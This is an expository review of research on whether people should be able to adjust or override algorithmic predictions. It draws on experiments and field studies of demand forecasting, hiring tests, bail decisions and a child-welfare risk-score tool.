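Research on newer AI systems has found much the same. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) cites a recent meta-analysis in which combinations of people and AI did not, on average, outperform the better of the two working alone. So when the algorithm is better than the person, an organization that can simply follow it should not expect to gain from adding the person. The paper argues that this conclusion is too pessimistic because researchers have paid too little attention to whether people learn as they work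 with the AI.

An employer may also require people to look at a prediction without requiring them to follow it, as in the bike-rental group with free adjustment. Everyone then sees the prediction, but their performance may not improve. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave professional radiologists an AI's predictions and found that their performance did not improve on average, partly because they gave the predictions too little weight. Professionals also often override tools that are already in place, so a requirement to consult an algorithm is much weaker than a rule that its output is final.

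### When the alternative is just as accurate

Sele and Chugunova's paper, subtitled "Increasing uptake, but decreasing accuracy of automated decision-making", appears to contradict the 2018 experiments mostly because its participants did something different when they turned the algorithm down.

Participants in Zurich chose between a model and an equally accurate person before each of four blocks of five students. The 184 who could adjust the recommendations found them already filled in, so accepting one took no effort. The other 108 could not change them. Nobody learned during the task how accurate the predictions were. One randomly chosen prediction determined a bonus of up to 15 Swiss francs.

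The option to adjust raised the model's share of choices from 66% to 73%, largely because more people chose the model in all four blocks. It also raised the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles (p = .04).

In the 2018 experiments, people who refused the model relied on their own judgment, which was much worse. In the Zurich experiment, people who refused it received another person's recommendation, which was nearly identical to the model's. Using the model therefore improved decisions by about zero, and Sele and Chugunova acknowledge that lower uptake could not have affected the quality of decisions. Their experiment measures the accuracy lost through adjustment but not the benefit of greater use.

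That loss in accuracy was small. If the alternative had been unaided judgment with an error of 24.50, as in the third Dietvorst experiment, the gains would have been 7.1 for the unchanged recommendations and 6.5 for the adjusted ones. Free adjustment would then have needed only 1.09 times the uptake to make up for it, far less than the 1.48 calculated from the 2018 data, where the people who adjusted freely had chosen to do so. The estimates for the bike rentals imply about 1.25. The uptake needed probably varies with the task and with how much people change the recommendations, but in most of these experiments letting people adjust them raised uptake by a factor of about 1.5, which would be enough in two of the three cases and barely enough in the other.

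Sele and Chugunova also examined which recommendations people changed. They classed a recommendation as a large error if it was at least 26 percentiles from the student's true result, as a quarter of them were. Participants changed 60% of the large errors and 64% of the other recommendations. When they made a change, they moved the large errors by 9.6 percentiles on average and the others by 11.3. An overseer who is supposed to catch the worst mistakes should change large errors more often and by more. Participants were also less likely to change very high or very low recommendations.

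A likely reason is that participants were given the same nine facts the model used. When a student's profile suggests an average result but the student scores near the top, both a person and a formula relying on that profile will predict too low a score. Someone who knew the student might have done better.

Whether a recommendation came from the algorithm or another person made no difference to how often people changed it. When they did change one, they moved it almost a percentile more if it came from a person. A random draw gave people in the adjustable group the source they had not wanted 40% of the time, so Sele and Chugunova could test whether people adjusted better when they got the source they wanted. They found no clear sign of this.

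Participants' changes were better than random. Random changes of about the same size and frequency would have raised the average error to around 19, so participants must have moved somewhat more often in the right direction than in the wrong one, or by larger amounts. But their changes were too large given how little they knew. All participants judged the same 20 students, though, and the large errors involved only about five of them. With another 20 students, the difference in accuracy might have been larger or might have disappeared. The statistical test doesn't reflect that uncertainty because it treats only the participants as a sample.

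In their summary of the study, Sele and Chugunova write that the trade-off probably depends on the setting, including how reliable the algorithm is, how much expertise the person has and whether the person can understand the algorithm's inputs. They conclude that including a person by default may be a mistake. Their participants, however, gave an average answer of 75 when asked how often a human should remain involved in important automated decisions, on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always).

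### Choosing when to rely on AI

Recent studies of more capable AI systems suggest that people still like to check the output. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), participants could reject an AI's help, use it with verification or delegate completely in each of 392 trials. They chose verification in 58.7% of trials, rejection in 29.1% and full delegation in 12.2%. Even when they rated their trust in the AI as high, they kept some control in 79.3% of trials. The 12.2% figure does not show how often people would use a fixed tool, because many of those who chose verification might have delegated if that had been the only way to get help.

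The trade-off between use and accuracy disappears if people's own contributions improve accuracy enough. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) describes 24 matches of a question-answering game in which 23 human experts could decide when and how to work with 16 AI agents. Teams of people and AI did better than either did alone. They missed a correct AI suggestion in only 3.7% of opportunities, and a wrong one misled them in 1.5%. Here accuracy improves more when people have discretion than when they must follow the AI, so giving them discretion would be worthwhile even if it attracted no additional users. The experts had knowledge of their own and could turn to the AI when they needed it, an advantage that participants in the student and bike-rental experiments lacked.

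Yet counting only how many people adopt an algorithm can lead a company to overestimate its influence considerably. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm* (2025) describes a market experiment in which many participants adopted a pricing algorithm but often overrode its recommendations. When it recommended a price of 4, they followed it between 50% and 79% of the time. They were especially likely to depart from recommendations to punish a competitor with low prices, and they prolonged the price wars that followed. The break-even formula avoids this problem only if someone measures the users' error, which includes the effect of their overrides.

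### When someone else decides whether to follow the advice

Sometimes one person adjusts a prediction and another decides whether to use it. For example, a banker may correct an algorithm's investment advice, which a customer then follows or ignores. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, tested this arrangement at one of Germany's largest savings banks in 2021. Twenty-seven bankers each assessed ten personal loans, first alone and then with a neural network's risk rating. The bankers made the final recommendation on whether to invest, and it differed from the network's in 30% of cases. Their recommendations were about 3 percentage points less accurate than the network's, but this difference could be due to chance. The data are compatible with effects ranging from a loss of about 8 points to a gain of about 2.

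The researchers then offered the bank's customers €100 to invest in each of ten loans. The 130 customers in the final sample decided once without advice and again after receiving it. On the four loans where both sources gave identical advice, customers followed it 79.2% of the time when they believed a banker had worked with the AI, and 68.3% when it came from the AI alone. Across all ten loans, after the researchers allowed for differences in the advice, the gap was 15.5 percentage points. Customers followed advice attributed only to the banker about as closely as advice attributed to both, so they were probably responding to a human's involvement rather than to the combination.

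The advice was right for seven of the ten loans regardless of its source, so following it more closely raised customers' payoffs. Yang and colleagues estimate that payoffs were 45% higher with the banker involved. However, they analyzed the logarithm of the payoff, which gives great weight to near-total losses, so the average gain in euros was probably much smaller. They also warn that the extra trust would have hurt customers if the advice had been poor. For each loan, customers saw the recommendation that bankers had made most often, which removes much of the inconsistency that a single banker would add.

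This benefit may not always appear. In *The Role of Expectations and Explicit Accuracy Information*, people expected combined advice from a human and an algorithm to be more accurate than advice from either alone, but they didn't use it more. Information about accuracy increased their use of advice from every source.

### Raising uptake without giving control

Adjustability should also be compared with other ways of raising uptake. In the example with the 2018 numbers, the fixed model would match free adjustment if its uptake rose from 32% to 51%, and bounded adjustment if it rose to 80%. Reaching 51% looks achievable, because uptake of the fixed model in the second Dietvorst experiment was 47% without any special effort to raise it. Reaching 80% would be much harder. *Interaction Context is Key* recommends that researchers test measures such as telling people how many others found the algorithm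 useful, which, if they worked, would raise uptake without reducing accuracy.

People may also be less reluctant to use algorithms than the older experiments suggest. In *Not So Averse After All*, Kotzian, Weißenberger and Prinz (2025) gave practitioners two forecasts, one from a person and one from either another person or an algorithm, and asked them to form their own from these. They found very little algorithm aversion. They argue that the usual experiments exaggerate it because participants are asked to abandon a forecast they have worked on. This objection applies less to the 2018 experiments, in which people made their first choice of method before predicting anything. But the finding suggests that a manager who receives forecasts from others may need no inducement to use an algorithm's.

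Supervision can also affect use and accuracy. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), some participants learned that a member of the research team would review how much they used an AI's recommendations. They used the recommendations less and gave fewer correct answers, even though their pay still depended only on their performance. A company that checks how much its employees rely on a tool could therefore lose some of the increase in use it hoped for when it let them adjust the tool.

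## How often do professionals override algorithms at work, and with what results?

Professionals change an algorithm's output in 8% to 92% of cases, depending on the workplace. In most of the workplaces described here, the changes seem to do more harm than good. Hiring managers who often overruled a job test hired people who left sooner. About 90% of the bail judges in one American city did worse than the algorithm they were overriding, though the other 10% did better. Planners at three manufacturers, however, made their sales forecasts slightly more accurate by adjusting them.

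Employers have good reasons to let people override algorithms. *Believing in Analytics*, by Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, describes pricing algorithms that tracked competitors' prices until one textbook cost $23 million. Another failure priced thousands of products at a penny and cost small sellers up to £100,000. Anyone checking those prices would have caught the errors. Zalando, a large European online retailer, has people watch for such cases. According to Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, algorithms price the vast majority of its products, while managers monitor the prices and can override them. Most overrides concern less obvious errors, though, and it is much harder to tell whether those overrides help.

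### The missing outcomes

Researchers know the right answer for every case in a laboratory, but at work they usually see only the results of the decision that was made. Suppose a manager at the imaginary company rejects the applicant the tool ranked fifth and hires the one it ranked ninth. After a year, the company knows how well the person it hired works, but it will never know how well the rejected applicant would have worked.

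Researchers could look instead at people the company hired with the same score as the fifth applicant, but the manager didn't choose them at random. If she turned him down because he was rude to the receptionist, the people she hired with his score were probably more polite, and they may have been better workers than he would have been.

The same problem arises in court, because nobody can see whether a jailed defendant would have missed a hearing if released. Suppose 100 defendants have the same low risk score, and 20 of them would miss a hearing or be arrested again if released. A judge detains 20 of the 100, including 10 of those who would. She releases the other 80, and 10 of them miss a hearing or are arrested again, a rate of 12.5%. A researcher who assumed the same rate for an algorithm that released all 100 would be wrong, because the true rate is 20%. The algorithm would look better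 than it is because the judge detained riskier defendants than average, and it would look worse than it is if she had detained safer ones.

An experiment can solve this problem by comparing cases in which people may override the algorithm with similar cases in which nobody may. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports one at a retailer of automobile spare parts, which measured how merchants' power to override a data-driven tool affected profit. Researchers who can't run an experiment have to get around the missing outcomes in other ways.

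### Demand forecasts

Sales forecasts largely avoid this problem. A company learns how much it sold whether or not a planner changed the forecast, so researchers can compare the accuracy of the software's forecast and the planner's for the same product. In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues did this for more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies: a pharmaceutical manufacturer, a food manufacturer, a manufacturer of household cleaning products and a retailer. The detailed figures here come from the team's 2006 working paper on these data, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*.

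The software extrapolated each product's past sales, mostly with variants of exponential smoothing, a method that averages past sales and gives recent ones more weight. Staff from forecasting, marketing, production and sales then met to review the results. They often knew about promotions or customers' plans that the software could not account for.

The manufacturers changed most of their monthly forecasts: 61% at the cleaning products company, 63% at the pharmaceutical company and 92% at the food company. The retailer changed 14% of its weekly forecasts in one product group and 8% in another. The rate across all four companies was only 19% because most of the data came from the retailer. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, report that the retailer's four forecasters had more than 26,000 forecasts to make every week, so they probably had no time to change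 more. Their low rate is therefore not evidence that they trusted the software. The pharmaceutical company held 17 review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of managers' time.

The researchers measured accuracy by the percentage error, which is the distance between the forecast and actual sales, divided by actual sales. For the forecasts that people changed, the errors before and after the change were:

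| | Number | Average before | Average after | Median before | Median after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 4,013 | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 3,392 | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Retailer, raised | 3,049 | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer, lowered | 2,409 | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

Lowering a forecast improved accuracy at both kinds of company. Raising one increased the average error, although the manufacturers' median error fell slightly. Their typical upward change was therefore harmless or mildly useful, but a minority of these changes were so far off that they raised the average error.

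The manufacturers' adjustments reduced the average error by 3.6 percentage points. Fildes and Goodwin calculate that the improvement would have been more than 20 points if these companies had made only the downward adjustments. That figure seems to describe only the forecasts that people lowered. Across all 7,405 forecasts that the manufacturers changed, the average improvement would have been about 9 points, still more than twice what they achieved.

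### Large and small changes

Large changes tended to improve accuracy more than small ones, which often made it worse. Fildes and Goodwin argue that planners make large changes only when they have solid information, because senior managers will notice if a large change goes wrong. They suspect that some planners make small changes mainly to show that they are doing their job.

The direction of the changes supports this explanation. When the manufacturers' planners raised a forecast by more than the median amount, sales turned out higher than the software had predicted in 74% of cases, compared with only 55% for smaller increases. When they lowered a forecast, sales turned out lower than predicted in 79% of cases for larger cuts and 63% for smaller ones. Telling planners to make larger changes would not help a company, because the size of a change matters only as a sign of what the planners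 know.

A change in the right direction improves a forecast as long as it is less than twice the size needed. If the software predicts 100 units and the company sells 120, any forecast between 100 and 140 is closer than the original. A change in the wrong direction always makes the forecast worse. At the manufacturers, 34% of upward changes and 28% of downward ones went in the wrong direction, and those upward changes raised the error by an average of 44 percentage points.

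Fildes and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to optimism. Of the forecasts the manufacturers raised, 66% turned out too high, compared with 46% of those they lowered. Planners may share their marketing colleagues' enthusiasm for a promotion, but they probably expect bad news only when they have good evidence for it.

### The retailer's odd results

At the retailer, upward changes doubled the average error, and half of them went in the wrong direction. Fildes and Goodwin found that its forecasters were often trying to estimate a level of demand that sales would rarely exceed, rather than sales themselves, so that the shops would not run out of stock. If the software predicted sales of 500 units, a forecaster might enter 550 to be safe. The higher number is a biased prediction of sales but may be a sensible stock order.

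The retailer's case is therefore little evidence that its staff had poor judgment. It does show that a company should separate the forecast from the safety margin, since other managers may read 550 as the expected sales and add their own margin. Nobody at the retailer had worked out how large the margin should be.

Forecasters often confuse predicting demand with planning stock. Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov (2024), in *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting*, describe earlier experiments in which forecasters considered the company's target for keeping products in stock, even when researchers told them to predict only the most likely demand and paid them for accuracy. In their own experiment with 313 people, more than 85% of them experienced forecasters, high targets led to especially inflated forecasts during promotions.

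### Problems with percentage errors

Percentage error exaggerates the harm from upward changes to a forecast. Davydenko, Fildes and Trapero Arenas (2010), in *Measuring the Accuracy of Judgmental Adjustments to SKU-level Demand Forecasts*, warn that percentage measures are generally unsuitable for evaluating adjustments, partly because many products have low sales. If a planner raises a forecast from 100 units to 150 and the company sells 200, the error falls from 50% to 25%. If the company sells 50, the error rises from 100% to 200%. The forecast's distance from actual sales changes by 50 units in both cases, but the percentage error rises four times as much in the second case as it falls in the first.

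The same arithmetic makes downward changes look better than they are, so the gap between upward and downward changes in the table is probably too large. But there is still a gap, because planners also got the direction wrong more often when they raised a forecast than when they lowered it, and that count doesn't depend on percentages.

Another problem is that sales can depend on the forecast. If a planner lowers a forecast and the company makes less of the product, it may run out, and the low sales will make the planner's forecast look accurate. The published figures don't show how often this happened.

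### Later evidence on forecasts

Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and analyzed them in the same way. Adjustments typically improved accuracy for just over half of the products. Upward changes were again more likely to make forecasts worse, while downward changes usually helped, particularly large ones. The pattern at the four companies was therefore not unique to them.

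But results vary widely around the average. Fahimnia and colleagues quote a range from 16.5% to 84.4% across the datasets, apparently for the share of products whose forecasts became more accurate. They also mention a pharmaceutical company whose experts adjusted about 90% of forecasts. A manager can't rely on the average to know whether adjustments help in her own company, but if the company stores both the software's original forecasts and the adjusted ones, she can easily find out.

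Most of this research tested people against simple software that used only past sales. A machine-learning model can also use prices, weather and holidays, which leaves less for people to add. Revilla, Saenz and Seifert (2023), in *Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, ran a retail field experiment with machine-learning forecasts. People made the biggest improvements to long-term forecasts when uncertainty was low, and were least likely to help with short-term forecasts when uncertainty was high.

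The finding about uncertainty matches the older data, in which adjustments worked better for products with steady sales. This is a problem in practice because planners may feel the strongest urge to intervene when sales are volatile. The finding about time may help explain the modest results at the four companies, where researchers looked only at forecasts for the next week or month.

Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl (2022), in *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting*, also studied planners who could change AI forecasts. They used 30 million daily forecasts for individual products and stores at a large European retailer. In *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, an account of the study by the university KLU, Khosrowabadi advises companies to help planners decide when to intervene.

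### Hiring against a test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015; journal version 2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied a job test that 15 firms introduced for low-skilled service work. The firms did not let the researchers name the job, but it resembled data entry or call center work. Applicants answered an online questionnaire about their skills, personality and likely behavior at work, and an algorithm rated about 48% of them green, 32% yellow and 20% red. Managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they preferred.

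The researchers measured success mainly by how long people stayed in the job. Among those whose employment had ended, half had left within 99 days. These early departures were expensive because the firms had paid for several weeks of training.

Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one did. They then divided the number of exceptions by the largest number possible with the same applicants and the same number of hires:

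exception rate = exceptions made ÷ exceptions possible

Suppose four green and four yellow applicants compete for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each. The yellow applicant was chosen over three green ones who weren't hired, which counts as three exceptions. If she had hired two yellow applicants, each would have been chosen over four green ones, for a total of eight exceptions, the most possible. Her exception rate is therefore 3 ÷ 8, or 37.5%. The average rate in the study was 22%.

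Introducing the hiring test increased the time people stayed in the job by just over 25% compared with the firms' previous methods, which relied on interviews and résumés, even though managers could overrule the test. The researchers could estimate this because locations adopted the test at different times.

Managers who made more exceptions hired workers who stayed for less time. At the same location and with similar applicants, an exception rate one standard deviation higher (roughly 10 percentage points) was associated with 6% shorter employment. The researchers estimate that a firm whose managers rarely made exceptions (at the 10th percentile) would keep its workers about 15% longer than one whose managers often did (at the 90th percentile). Locations with many exceptions also gained less from the test. Where the exception rate was one standard deviation above average, the gain in length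 of employment fell from just over 25% to about 9%.

These comparisons don't require knowing how the rejected applicants would have performed. If managers made exceptions only when they knew something useful, those who made more exceptions should have hired better people. But managers who make many exceptions may also be worse at choosing among applicants with the same color, in which case overruling the test would not explain all of the difference.

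Hoffman and colleagues therefore looked at applicants whom a manager passed over in one month but who were hired at the same workplace in a later month, because they could observe how these workers performed. Green applicants in this group stayed about 4% longer than the yellow applicants hired ahead of them, a difference that could be due to chance. The evidence against hiring red applicants was stronger. Green applicants who had been passed over for red ones stayed about 14% longer than the red ones did, and yellow applicants stayed about 12% longer. Applicants who are still available months later may not be typical, but the researchers found no link between the delay and the quality of the workers.

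A more serious gap is that the data don't include job offers. If every green applicant turned the job down and the manager then hired a yellow one, the hire would be wrongly counted as an exception. The results held when the researchers looked only at groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this was less likely to happen. Among the 62,427 workers whose hourly output they could measure, the researchers also found no sign that managers had accepted shorter employment in return for faster workers.

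This study shows that many exceptions were mistakes, but it does not show that managers should make none. Hoffman and colleagues warn that strict limits on exceptions could demoralize managers and waste the knowledge of the good ones. They also note that the hiring managers generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Managers who fill skilled jobs in their own teams might do better.

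### Bail decisions

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023; journal version 2025) compared individual judges with an algorithm, using 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. By law, the judges had to release most defendants while minimizing misconduct, which the researchers defined as missing a court date or being rearrested before the case ended.

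The algorithm added up points for facts such as the defendant's age and prior convictions. It recommended detention for the 16% of defendants with the highest risk scores for a new arrest, and release for the rest, sometimes with conditions such as regular check-ins. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes.

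A judge can override the algorithm simply because she is more lenient than its designers, and then her overrides tell us nothing about her ability to predict misconduct. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she released 80% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores:

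effect of discretion = the judge's misconduct rate − the algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

The judge's rate is visible in the records. The algorithm's rate is not, because she detained some of the people whom the algorithm would have released. The researchers estimated it in three steps:

1. They used the fact that the court assigned judges to shifts in a way that was close to random, so that different judges saw similar defendants at the same time and place.
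2. For the defendants below a given risk score, they plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the people she released. Some judges released nearly all of these defendants, so their figures came close to the average for the whole group.
3. They drew a line through the judges' results and extended it to a release rate of 100%, which gave the misconduct rate if everyone in the group had gone free.

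The estimate was 13.8% for defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing and 14.7% for all defendants. The researchers repeated this for other risk scores, which gave them a comparison for every judge.

Judges increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 15%. After allowing for chance, Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. They also estimate that 69% did worse than if they had released the same share of defendants at random. At the judges' existing release rates, the algorithm would have prevented about 300 offenses a year.

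The comparison with random release is the most striking result, but also one of the least certain. The people whom the judges released had a misconduct rate of 15.9%, higher than the 14.7% estimated for all defendants. Since judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply a rate of about 9% for those they detained, so the judges seem to have detained safer people than they released. But if the 14.7% estimate were too low by one percentage point, the rate for detained defendants would be about 15%, close to the rate for those released. The 69% also has a standard error of 14 points, compared with 6 points for the 90%.

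These conclusions depend on the random assignment of judges. Without it, the researchers could only have assumed the best or the worst about every detained defendant, and the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%. Because judges were randomly assigned, even a more cautious method that made fewer assumptions about the detained defendants put the share at 87% or more.

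Other goals, such as preventing violent crime or treating racial groups more equally, are unlikely to explain some judges' poor results. The findings were similar when the researchers counted only violent offenses or weighted each offense by its cost to society. The judges who predicted misconduct better also tended to produce smaller racial disparities.

### Comparing the workplaces

| Setting | How often people changed the output | Average result | Differences between users |
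|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts, three manufacturers | 61% to 92% of forecasts | Error of changed forecasts fell by 3.6 points | Not reported |
| Forecasts, retailer | 8% to 14% of forecasts | Error of changed forecasts rose by about 13 points | Not reported |
| Job test | 22% of possible exceptions | Employment 6% shorter for each standard deviation in the exception rate | 15% gap between managers with few and many exceptions |
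| Bail | 18% of recommendations | Misconduct rose by 2.4 points | 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, 10% better |

The override rates measure different things. A planner who changes a forecast from 500 units to 501 has adjusted it, but a judge who thinks a defendant is slightly riskier than his score suggests will usually still follow the algorithm's recommendation. So override rates for yes-or-no recommendations leave out many small disagreements. The hiring figure is a share of possible exceptions, not of people hired.

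A low override rate also does not mean that the algorithm determined the other decisions. The bail judges followed 82% of the recommendations, but they would have made many of those decisions anyway. The release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation changed from release to detention, which is a better measure of the algorithm's influence. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive recommendations, and found that a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases.

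Following an algorithm more closely does not always improve results. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing reelection were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed, and the judges soon returned to their earlier behavior. They had probably become more cautious without getting better at telling which recommendations to reject.

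Judges who frequently overrode the algorithm did no worse than those who rarely did. In the hiring study, by contrast, managers who made more exceptions had worse results. An employer therefore can't assume that the people who override most often make the most mistakes. Among the characteristics of judges that Angelova and colleagues examined, including experience, only a past career in law enforcement was clearly related to performance. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

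Results in medicine are similarly mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite research finding that many physicians did no better than chance at deciding when to depart from treatment guidelines for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. Other research they cite found that physicians and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know more.

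Differences in judges' performance seem to last. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half and found a correlation of .64 between performance in the two, after allowing for chance. Forcing every judge to follow the algorithm would probably reduce misconduct overall but lose the contribution of the few who improve on it. Letting only those few override it would be better, if the court could identify them. But even with an average of about 610 cases per judge, the researchers considered most of the individual estimates too imprecise to do this reliably.

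## Can users tell when the algorithm is wrong?

Users can sometimes tell, mainly when they have information the algorithm lacks or can see that one of its inputs is wrong. When a technical fault made some risk scores too low at a child-welfare hotline, workers still sent investigators to many of the affected families. People who have only the same information as the algorithm are poor at picking out its errors, and even people with extra information often give it too much or too little weight. Across 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, people working with AI did worse on average than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Studies from 2026 suggest that people now gain more by accepting good advice than by correcting bad advice.

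### A promotion the software doesn't know about

Even an algorithm that makes the best possible use of its inputs will make errors, because the inputs never contain everything that matters. A person who sees only the same inputs can beat it only by luck. To improve on it reliably, she must have information the algorithm lacks or notice that an input is wrong, and then change the prediction by about the right amount.

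Suppose a planner orders ten drinks for a supermarket chain, and the forecasting software predicts sales of 500 crates for each. Leaving aside random variation in sales, the software is right about nine of them. The tenth is lemonade. The marketing department has told the planner about a half-price offer that will sell an extra 200 crates, and nobody has entered the offer into the software. The planner's own forecasts include the offer, but they miss by 100 crates, too high as often as too low. Her average errors, in crates, would be:

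| What she does | Nine other drinks | Lemonade | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses her own forecasts | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Follows the software | 0 | 200 | 20 |
| Goes halfway between the two | 50 | 100 | 55 |
| Adds 200 crates to the lemonade forecast only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Going halfway gives nearly three times the error of following the software, because it gives too little weight to what she knows about lemonade and too much to her guesses about the other drinks. It would be more accurate than following the software only if she had private information of this kind about more than a third of the drinks.

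Her adjustment can reduce the error even if she misjudges the effect of the offer. If she adds only 120 crates, her average error is 8, compared with 20 for the software. But she has to know that the software doesn't already account for the offer. If a colleague had already entered it, the software would predict 700 crates, and her extra 200 would create an error as large as the one she was trying to prevent.

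### The same weight every time

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, found that people tend to use the halfway strategy, or something like it. They call it "naïve advice weighting":

final prediction = w × algorithm's prediction + (1 − w) × own prediction

Here w is the weight on the algorithm. It is the same "weight on advice" that Logg and colleagues measured, and the naïve part is that people keep it constant whether or not they know something extra. The resulting error has two parts:

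error = w × effect of the private information − (1 − w) × error in her own prediction

When w is high, the first part is large and she follows the algorithm too closely when she has valuable information, while a low w makes the second part large and she departs from the algorithm too much when she has none. No constant weight removes both parts, and in the lemonade example none beats following the software.

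In an online experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products with access to an algorithm's predictions. They tended to give those predictions the same weight for every product, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%. A person's average weight on an algorithm is therefore a poor measure of how well she uses it. A planner with an average weight of 0.5 might choose the midpoint between her own forecast and the algorithm's every time, or she might follow the algorithm exactly for half of the products and correctly overrule it for the rest.

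In a second experiment, showing users which features the algorithm used reduced prediction error by 25%, even though they could not see how it combined them. A planner who reads that the software uses past sales, price and weather can work out that it doesn't take the offer into account. In a third experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues steered users away from averaging and toward changing predictions only on the basis of their private information, which reduced error by 34%.

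These improvements are large enough that much of the damage seems avoidable. A 25% reduction reverses a 33% increase, and a 34% reduction reverses one of about 52%. But in the bike-rental replication, showing people how the model worked made no clear difference to their accuracy. Those participants had no information that the model lacked, so learning what it left out could not help them much.

### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

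Users may also be able to correct an algorithm when its input is faulty. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied an example from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When somebody reports possible child abuse or neglect to the county's hotline, a call worker decides whether to "screen in" the case, or open an investigation. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that summarizes hundreds of items from public records in a risk score from 1 to 20. The tool estimates how likely the authorities are to remove the child from the home and how likely someone is to call about the child again. If the score for removal is 18 or more, the tool labels the case a mandatory screen-in, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

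After the tool went into use, the county discovered that some database queries wrongly returned zeros. Most scores were correct or nearly so, but some were far off. The researchers calculated the scores the tool should have shown, then compared the workers' decisions with both the displayed and the corrected scores. Their data covered 11,802 cases from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding those in which the worker had no discretion.

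Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers screened in almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and around 30% of the others. The extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile. Where the displayed score was too low, more than half of the investigations led the agency to provide services to the family, compared with 15% for the other cases in that range. Workers also screened in about the same share of families who should have had the mandatory label whatever score was displayed, even when the displayed score for removal was more than 12 points too low.

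Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They screened in 57% of the cases that had received the mandatory label by mistake, compared with 66% of all cases with that label, so most of the mislabeled families were still investigated. Below the highest range of scores, workers treated cases with inflated scores much like cases with correct ones.

This doesn't prove that the workers noticed the errors. A worker who ignored the score would also screen in riskier families more often, because she would hear about the danger on the phone. But the workers did pay attention to the score. Among cases that deserved the mandatory label, the share they screened in rose from 58% before the tool to 71% afterwards, while the overall rate stayed around 45%. They apparently used the score as one source among several, which limited the harm when it was wrong.

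De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest this worked because the workers heard the call and could look up the correct values in the records themselves. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the raw data. Workers hired later might rely more on the score. The bail judges whose overrides mostly did harm had less information, usually just a written report.

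The study is a limited test of accuracy. Its main comparison is with the tool's corrected score rather than with what happened to the children, and the figures on services cover only the families that workers chose to investigate. It also concerns only errors that anybody with the right records could check. Even with perfect inputs, an algorithm will score some families too low because the future is uncertain, and nobody could identify those families from records.

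### Judging accuracy from the same facts

*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) reports experiments with people who knew almost nothing about each case that the model didn't. On Mechanical Turk, 1,156 people predicted whether criminal defendants would miss a court date or be rearrested before trial, and 732 predicted whether borrowers would default on a loan. Each participant rated the likelihood in 40 real cases from 0% to 100%. Participants saw the facts that a machine-learning model had used, plus the defendants' race and sex. Some worked without the model's prediction, and the others saw it in one of five forms.

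Each prediction earned a score of 1 − (prediction − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the bad event happened and 0 if it didn't. A prediction of 30% therefore scores 0.91 if the borrower repays and 0.51 if he defaults. The average scores for people alone, for people who simply saw the model's number, and for the model were:

| | People alone | People with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
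| Defendants | .750 | .774 | .803 |
| Loans | .757 | .802 | .823 |

People predicted more accurately when they saw the model's prediction, but still less accurately than the model, as in the earlier experiments with free adjustment. Green and Chen then asked whether people could tell how good the predictions were. They showed the model's prediction in five ways for two kinds of case, which made ten groups. More confident participants did not predict better in any group, and in two they predicted worse. People who rated the model as more accurate had not seen better predictions from it, and in three groups they had seen worse ones. Participants in only one group relied more on the model when its prediction was closer to the outcome, and those in three groups relied on it less.

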